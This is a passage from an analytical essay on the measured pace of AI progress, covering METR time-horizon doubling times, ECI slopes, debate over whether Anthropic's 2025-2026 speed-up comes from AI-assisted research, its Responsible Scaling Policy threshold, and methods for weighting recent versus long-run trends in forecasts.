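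The slope also depends on which of the company's models the analyst follows. In dprkay's refits, the recent Opus models rise by 34.8 points a year and the Mythos models, which are a larger class, by 27 to 29. Those rates can't both continue for long, because Opus would overtake Mythos. dprkay suggests that Opus is catching up by *distillation*, which means training one model on the output of a stronger one. If so, some of the steepness of the Opus line comes from the Mythos jump and will end once the gap has closed.

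### Did an earlier speed-up arrive late?

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong, nostalgebraist raises a different objection to METR's assessment. He accepts that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled but questions whether this is a new kind of event. The public ECI trend had already shown a break in 2024, which Epoch AI linked to the rise of reasoning models. When nostalgebraist looks at each company separately, that break appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. OpenAI sped up, overtook the others and led for a while, so its trend became the industry's trend.

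Anthropic's break came in late 2025 and looks much the same, with a sudden doubling of the slope and a roughly straight line on either side. It is visible in the ordinary ECI without any internal models. Two companies each sped up once, at different times, but the industry frontier did not speed up twice and is not moving at four times its original pace.

The second change may have little effect on the frontier's slope. Suppose company A leads and goes from 8 points a year to 16 in 2024, while company B goes from 9 to 18 in late 2025 and soon takes the lead. B's slope doubles, but the frontier's slope stays at 16 until B overtakes A, then rises to 18, an increase of one eighth. The public record fits this so far, since the best ECI score kept rising in the first half of 2026 at close to the pace it had held since 2024.

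A total can also accelerate when none of its parts does. Todd gives the example of AI company revenue. OpenAI's has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Their combined growth, with other frontier companies included, rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026, largely because Anthropic became a bigger share of the total. A capability frontier similarly accelerates when a company that was always improving faster takes the lead, even if no company's own rate of improvement has changed.

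nostalgebraist then asks why the two breaks should have different causes. The usual explanation for OpenAI's is reinforcement learning for reasoning on a large scale. Nobody credited coding agents, which weren't good enough in 2024. If that kind of training doubled OpenAI's pace without help from AI researchers, it could have done the same for Anthropic a year later.

This would also make METR's warning about the baseline concrete. March 2024 to October 2025 was a fast period for the industry but a slow one for Anthropic. If Anthropic was slow only because it had not yet adopted a method its rival was already using, the 1.9 figure measures how much it gained by catching up.

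This account has a timing problem. Anthropic's first model with a reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, about eight months before the break. The break would therefore have to come from a later increase in the scale of the training, not from the introduction of reasoning, and outsiders don't know when Anthropic made that increase.

METR's findings are partly compatible with the objection. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. It disagrees with nostalgebraist mostly about why the faster pace has lasted. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez summarises the argument that a hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it continued.

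That reasoning counts against a one-off gain but not against nostalgebraist's explanation, because OpenAI's faster pace also lasted. The reasoning models on the public ECI have stayed close to a straight line since September 2024. If large-scale reinforcement learning can sustain a faster slope at one company for almost two years, it can explain a single year of faster progress at another without any further cause.

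Later data could help distinguish catching up from AI assistance. If Anthropic was catching up, its slope should stay near the new rate rather than double again. If AI assistance is the main cause and keeps improving, the slope should keep rising, and OpenAI, which also has strong coding agents, should show a second break of its own.

### What the evidence on causes can support

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster scaling of training compute. Anthropic's use of compute was already growing, and steady growth in compute should produce a steady slope. Compute could explain the steeper slope only if it had started growing faster than before, and METR found that it had not.

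This rules out the simplest explanation but not others. A company can keep its total compute on trend and move a larger share of it into reinforcement learning, which is what nostalgebraist's account requires. It can also divide compute unevenly between models. dprkay finds it hard to see Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.7 as anything but a jump, and suggests that Mythos Preview may have been on the compute trend while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it. METR could examine both possibilities because it had figures for compute in each area of training, which readers of the public version don't have.

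METR estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The percentage applies only to the extra speed. If the new pace is 1.9 times the old one, the extra speed is 0.9 times the old pace. AI would then contribute 0.72 and other causes 0.18, so without AI, Anthropic would still be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. Rodriguez notes that most of the reasoning behind the 80% is redacted.

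The estimate is a little hard to reconcile with the chart. If AI's share was small in late 2025 and is 80% now, while the slope has been constant since October 2025, the other causes must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. Cotra's essay suggests how this could happen. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so a one-off boost wears off and only a growing supply of research labour can maintain the pace. Alternatively, the slope was not constant, and dprkay's guess of 1.5 followed by 2 is more accurate.

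In interviews, staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and makes few fully autonomous contributions. But by dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes pointed to new hires. One of them ranked hiring first among the causes, and the other put it in the top two. A third researcher preferred a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

Staff surveys suggest much more strongly that AI was the cause. In informal polls on Slack, employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026)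 had also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers of this kind.

### How much faster would researchers have to be?

Cotra argues that a figure of that size is roughly what a doubling of overall progress would require. Capability depends on *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The growth rates of the two parts add up. Let $w$ be the share of past growth that came from algorithms. If total growth doubles while compute grows as before, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor of

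$$\frac{2-(1-w)}{w} = \frac{1+w}{w}$$

This is 3 if algorithms supplied half of past growth and 2.5 if they supplied two thirds, which matches Cotra's range of about 2.5–3. She then widens the range to 2–3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that progress grows with the square root of labour. Making progress 2 to 3 times faster then requires labour to speed up 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10 because discoveries have become harder to find after several months of faster progress. She notes that this closely matches the 12 times that employees reported.

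The match is less impressive when METR's interval is taken into account. If algorithms supplied half of past growth, a total speed-up of 1.5 requires researchers to be 4 times as fast, and one of 2.8 requires them to be 21 times as fast, even before allowing for harder discoveries. A survey answer of 12 falls well within that range, and would have done so for almost any ratio METR might have found. The calculation does show that AI could have caused a doubling only by making researchers much faster, which is a reason to doubt that it did if its true effect on them is small.

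Direct records of what Anthropic's agents accomplish in real research would be a better check than opinions. OpenAI has published success rates on its internal tasks, but Naam points out that Anthropic has released nothing with the same detail and quality.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase is plausibly attributable to AI automating that research rather than to compute or other inputs. Rodriguez reports that by the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to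 be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this point. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi. In early November, the company said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR separately reviewed the August report on the same day as it published its main assessment. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

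Cotra goes further and reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Her reading relies on METR's overall judgement of about twice the old pace and on the words "plausibly attributable", which require only weak evidence of the cause.

The AECI result alone can't show whether the true ratio is above 2, because its interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 and so includes values well below and well above 2. Read as a rough probability range, the interval implies about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. With the same relative precision, an estimate would have to be at least about 2.5 for its whole interval to lie above 2, and below about 1.4 for its whole interval to lie below 2. The published estimates, which range from 1.5 to 1.9, all fall between those two values.

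The wording of the rule therefore matters more than a more precise estimate of the ratio. If AI must account for a whole doubling and supplies 80% of the extra speed, the total ratio must reach 2.25. If AI only has to plausibly explain most of a doubling, a ratio of 2 is enough. The phrase "fastest sustained rate" is harder to interpret. If large-scale reinforcement learning, rather than AI assistance, caused most of the speed-up in late 2025, the faster rate could count as one that Anthropic reached before AI contributed much, provided it would have lasted. On that reading, the threshold would be twice the faster rate, and Anthropic could still be far from reaching it.

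McCandlish promised in early November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands relative to the policy. More data alone may not bring agreement. If the pace holds and models keep arriving at the same rate, a second year of data will cut the error in the recent slope by a factor of about 2.8. But even if the baseline were known exactly, the interval for a true ratio of 1.9 would still run from about 1.8 to 2.2, which includes 2.

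## How are the slopes reported, and how should a forecast use them?

In 2026, journalists, AI companies and forecasters variously wrote that METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, four months or 89 days. All three figures come from the same record. They differ mainly because they cover different years, and a reader who sees only one often can't tell which years it covers.

### One record, several doubling times

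Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a Sky News report from February, says AI is getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. The length of the tasks AI can complete is doubling, which isn't the same as AI becoming twice as good. The report adds that the latest results show the trend speeding up, but it gives no faster figure, so readers are left with a full-history slope that the report itself implies is out of date.

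Newsroom America made the opposite mistake when it gave a four-month figure for METR's original plot. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, gives both slopes and the year the faster one began. The writer Dror Poleg maintains a chart that also gives two slopes, based on a later METR results file with 26 models.

| Where the figure appears | Doubling time | Period covered | Success rate | Interval for the slope |
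|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast FM | 7 months | not given | 50% | none |
| Newsroom America | 4 months | not given | not given | none |
| *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* | 7 and 3.5 months | "past years"; since 2024 | 50% | none |
| Poleg | 188 and 129 days | whole record; since 2023 | 50% | none |
| METR's January 2026 table | 89 days | since 2024 | 50% | none for this period |

Three other organisations give a doubling time of about four months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says "roughly every four months", but that phrase alone doesn't specify the period, success rate or uncertainty interval. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the figure at 4 to 4.5 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026). That range is much narrower than METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023, which runs from 3.5 to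 5.3 months.

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute fitted its own line to METR's 80% horizons and got a doubling time of 4.2 months. That figure should be compared with the 213 days, or seven months, that METR first found at 80% success, not with the 89 days, which is for a different success rate.

The ECI has the same problem. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, compares a slope of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, on OpenAI's internal version of the index, with Epoch AI's slope of 14 points a year since late 2024. It gives both start dates, which most reports don't. But the two slopes come from different versions of the index and cover different periods, so the 17% gap between them is not evidence of a speed-up.

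### From twelve hours to a working month

The choice of slope matters most when someone extends it. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and a working month is about 167 hours. The number of doublings between them is

$$\log_2\frac{167}{12} = 3.8$$

At 196.5 days per doubling, that takes 2.0 years and ends in February 2028. At 88.6 days, it takes 0.9 years and ends in January 2027.

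The two doubling times date from January 2026, before METR corrected its curve fitting, while the 12-hour estimate came after the correction. This mismatch has little effect here, since using METR's first, uncorrected estimate of about 14.5 hours would bring the later date forward by less than two months and the earlier one by less than one month.

The uncertainty in the starting point is much larger. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and the table shows how the forecast changes at each end of that interval.

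| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | At 196.5 days each | At 88.6 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 5.1 | 2.7 years | 1.2 years |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 2.0 years | 0.9 years |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | 0.7 years | 0.3 years |

A high starting point with the slow slope gives an earlier arrival date than a middling starting point with the fast slope. When METR announced its first results in March 2025, it noted that even a tenfold error in the measurements would move the arrival date by only about two years, which is right for a seven-month doubling time. With an 89-day doubling time, the same error moves the date by less than ten months, so the starting point affects the date less when the slope is faster.

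The explainer for policymakers shows how easily a forecast's starting point can be left unclear. It extends the seven-month trend and gives 2028 as the date for tasks that take a person a week, 2029 for a month and 2031 for a year. The same trend gives early 2027, spring 2028 and mid-2030 if it starts from Opus 4.6's 12 hours and a week means 40 working hours. The published dates fit if a week means all 168 hours, or if the forecast starts from the old trend line, which stood at about three hours in February 2026, instead of from Opus 4.6's higher value. Either choice delays the forecast by about a year, and the explainer doesn't give its method.

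### The case for each slope

The best argument for forecasting with the recent slope is that companies now train models differently. Early models in METR's record improved mostly through larger size and more training text. If reasoning and large-scale reinforcement learning drive current progress, the pace from 2019 to 2023 is a poor guide to it.

METR made a cautious version of this argument in its March 2025 announcement. It saw reasons to think that recent trends predict future performance better than trends from before 2024, and calculated that fitting only 2024 and 2025 data would move the forecast date for AI completing month-long tasks about 2.5 years earlier. By late 2026, there was no obvious sign that the fast period was ending. According to Infobae, METR's study of Anthropic found no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data to continued progress over the next 12 months,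 although METR had little confidence in that conclusion.

The argument for the longer record is that the new methods may have brought a gain that companies can't repeat. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 that companies had scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. They started from almost nothing, so the earlier tenfold increases added very little to the total. If reinforcement learning now costs as much as all other training, another tenfold increase would multiply the total cost by 5.5 (from 1 + 1 to 1 + 10). Training compute has historically grown three- to fourfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*, and at that rate companies would need about 15 to 19 months for one such increase.

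The forum post predicts a slowdown for this reason, but a slowdown would not undo the gains already made. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, horizons would be about ten times longer than after two years of doubling every seven months, a difference of about two extra years of progress on the slower trend. A forecaster who returns to the long-run slope should therefore start it from the current level, unless there is reason to think that level is a measurement error.

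Both arguments are about causes, and the trend lines can't settle them. Recent slopes are also mostly estimated from short, noisy periods of data, which is a separate reason for caution even if the new training methods can keep producing gains for a long time.

### Weighting the two slopes

A forecaster who is unsure which slope to use can average them. The average should be taken in doublings per year because these, unlike doubling times, add up over time. METR's two figures equal 1.9 and 4.1 doublings a year. With equal weights, the average is 3.0, or one doubling every 122 days. Averaging the doubling times instead would give 143 days, which gives the slower trend more weight than intended.

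Equal weights are only a starting point. If the two slopes are unbiased forecasts with unrelated errors, the weight on the recent slope that gives the smallest expected squared error is

$$w = \frac{e_L^2}{e_L^2 + e_R^2}$$

where $e_L$ is the typical error from using the long-run slope as a forecast and $e_R$ is the typical error from using the recent one. Each has two sources, the error in measuring the slope and the chance that the future pace will be different. The long-run slope has little measurement error but may describe a period that is over. The recent slope may be badly measured, and the fast period may also end.

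Suppose a forecaster sets $e_L$ at 1.0 doubling a year and allows 0.7 for the chance that the recent pace won't last. Both numbers are judgements. For the recent slope's measurement error, the forecaster can use the standard errors from the two earlier examples, 0.22 for 14 models over two years and 1.34 for four models over six months. Squaring each standard error, adding $0.7^2$ and taking the square root gives $e_R$ for that example.

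| Models behind the recent slope | $e_R$ | Weight on the recent slope | Combined slope, doublings a year | Time from 12 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 over two years | 0.73 | 65% | 3.3 | 1.1 years |
| 4 over six months | 1.51 | 30% | 2.5 | 1.5 years |

The same recent slope of 4.1 deserves about twice the weight in the first row. With 14 models, measurement error hardly matters and nearly all the doubt is about whether the pace will last, so more models from the same period would barely change the weight.

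A single combined slope can also mislead. A forecaster might think progress is equally likely to continue at the fast pace or drop back to the slow one, which would put the horizon a year later at about 210 hours or about 44. The combined slope gives 95 hours, which matches neither case. It also implies that the horizon probably won't pass 100 hours within the year, although the forecaster's own beliefs put the chance at 50%. It is better to keep the two cases separate and average their probabilities at the end.

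The weights should also depend on how far ahead the forecast looks, with the recent slope getting most weight over the next few months and less with each year after that. Suppose the fast pace lasts one more year and then drops to the slow one. The model reaches 167 hours in 0.9 years, before the slowdown begins. But it takes 2.7 years to reach a working year of 2,000 hours, compared with 1.8 years if the fast pace continues and 4.0 if the slow pace starts immediately.

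Forecasters make such adjustments, usually without a formula. One developer of the AI Futures Project's model had earlier used a present doubling time of 5.5 months, which he described as slower than the recent trend, partly to allow for a temporary acceleration. The group changed its forecasts substantially in November 2026, after METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi (thezvi), reports that Eli Lifland's median date for an AI that could take over AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027. The group called METR's report the biggest influence on its new forecasts. Zvi agreed with the direction of the change but thought some people were overreacting, and asked why anyone's forecast should be so sensitive to the exact points on one graph.

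### What happened after earlier claims

We can test METR's March 2025 doubling times against two models from 2026. Those doubling times were 212 days for the whole record and 104 days (later 143) for 2024 alone. All three trend lines in the table start at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 56 minutes.

| Model | METR's estimate | Every 104 days | Every 143 days | Every 212 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
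| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 9.4 hours | 5.0 hours | 2.9 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 14.1 hours | 6.7 hours | 3.5 hours |

The slope from six models gave the best forecast, while the long-run slope gave one that was too low by a factor of at least four. The six-model slope's success was partly luck, since the better-founded doubling time of 143 days did clearly worse than the 104 days it replaced. METR's new task suite also raised recent models' estimates somewhat. Still, a forecaster who ignored the recent slope because it came from so few models would have made the largest error.

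People who expected a further speed-up did worse in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 was a real possibility, because companies were scaling up reinforcement learning so quickly. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours, and Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months after GPT-5. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically, and concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before but had brought no very large jumps. METR's doubling time for the 2024 models was 104 days, far from Greenblatt's 185, so one year of releases gives only a very rough estimate of the trend.

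In spring 2026, Todd used Anthropic's index to forecast that Mythos Preview would have an 80% horizon of around six hours, which would be six months of progress in two months. Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that METR's value was four hours. With a four-month doubling time, the shortfall is a little over two months of progress, so Mythos Preview was still ahead of trend, but by much less than Todd expected. Todd also estimated a horizon of about 40 hours at 50% success, which can't be checked because METR's longest task takes 30 hours.

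The UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity estimates erred in the other direction. The institute measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete on their own. It first estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months, which makes the slope 1.7 times as steep. Newer models then exceeded the faster trend. The institute said it was too early to call this a new trend.

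That restraint was reasonable, because a third estimate fitted straight after a surprisingly strong result would probably have been too steep. But two surprises in the same direction also suggest that growth is faster than estimated, since new models would fall below the line about as often as above it if the estimate were unbiased. A forecaster could keep 4.7 months as the central figure and still put more probability on faster growth than on slower.

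Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project was similarly surprised. He had expected benchmark trends to slow if anything, and had put the probability of an acceleration like the one in late 2026 at only about 4%. These cases favour recent slopes over long-run ones, but they all come from less than two years of mostly fast progress, and they share models and data. Always extrapolating the latest slope would work well during any such period but would overestimate progress once it slowed.

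### Naam's objection from real research tasks

Naam thinks the argument over slopes misses a larger problem, because both slopes describe benchmarks. He compares benchmark performance with what AI agents accomplish in real research at AI companies. The agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He has already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The METR 80% horizons predicted from ECI scores are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one.

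A gap of that size is not by itself evidence about the slope. If the horizon on real tasks were always 33 times shorter than on the benchmark (five doublings), it would reach any given length 2.7 years later on the slow trend and 1.2 years later on the fast one. Forecasts of practical effects would be too early but would have the right pace. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trends predict.

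METR partly explains the size of the gap. Its human times come from skilled people who are new to the task, like a freelancer in the first week of a job. METR says these times probably overstate how long an expert would need, and that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. Naam acknowledges this and expects newcomers to take up to ten times as long as experts. That leaves a factor of at least three unexplained.

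On the growth of the gap, the success rate makes a surprising difference. The S-curves fitted earlier to the success rates that OpenAI published also give a rough 80% horizon:

| OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 18 months |

Agents improved almost as fast as the four-month benchmark trends at 50% success, but barely improved at 80%. The success curve got flatter between March and October because success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks. The 80% figures are less reliable because they extend the curve to tasks about ten times shorter than those in the data. But if they are even roughly right, they cast doubt on METR's expectation that horizons at higher success rates will follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%. They also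 support Marcus's argument in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a chart of 50% success doesn't address reliability, the main weakness of current AI.

There are two reasons to hesitate before concluding that real progress is slow. First, June to October spans only four months, which is shorter than almost any of the windows that critics of fast slopes object to. Second, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI warns that employees may have given agents a different mix of tasks as the models improved. If they handed over harder work of the same length, the success rates understate the improvement. METR's suite avoids this problem by keeping its tasks fixed, but those tasks are less like real work.

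Naam's evidence is therefore strong evidence that a 12-hour horizon does not mean 12 hours of dependable work, but weaker evidence against the slope. In September, OpenAI expected that overall research progress would probably not keep up with its measures of agent use and success, because research has many other bottlenecks. A forecast of effects inside a company needs a separate estimate of how benchmark gains carry over, and there is less than a year of public data to base it on.

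### What a report of a faster slope should state

Readers first need to know which window the slope covers and why, including whether the analyst chose the start date before or after seeing the bend in the trend. The doubling times for neighbouring start dates belong beside the main figure, because a table of three windows is more informative than the steepest window accompanied by a long defence. For METR's chart, readers need the success rate just as much.

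The report should give the number of models after the start date and the rule for including them, such as whether only record-setters count. It should also state which sources of uncertainty its interval covers, especially whether it accounts for which models companies happened to release.

The report should name the edition of the data it uses and list any changes since the last one. Poleg's chart has 188 days where METR's January table has 196, and both are correct. If tasks, scoring or models have changed, running the old analysis on the new data shows how much of the new slope comes from the revision.

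A full statement of METR's 89-day figure would read roughly like this. On the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, as of January 2026, the 50% horizon doubled every 89 days across nine state-of-the-art models released from the start of 2024 to November 2025. The window starts at the beginning of a calendar year. METR published no interval, but five of the models give a rough range of 69 to 135 days. Starting in 2023 gives 131 days, and the previous task suite gives 109. METR's March 2026 correction probably adds a few days.
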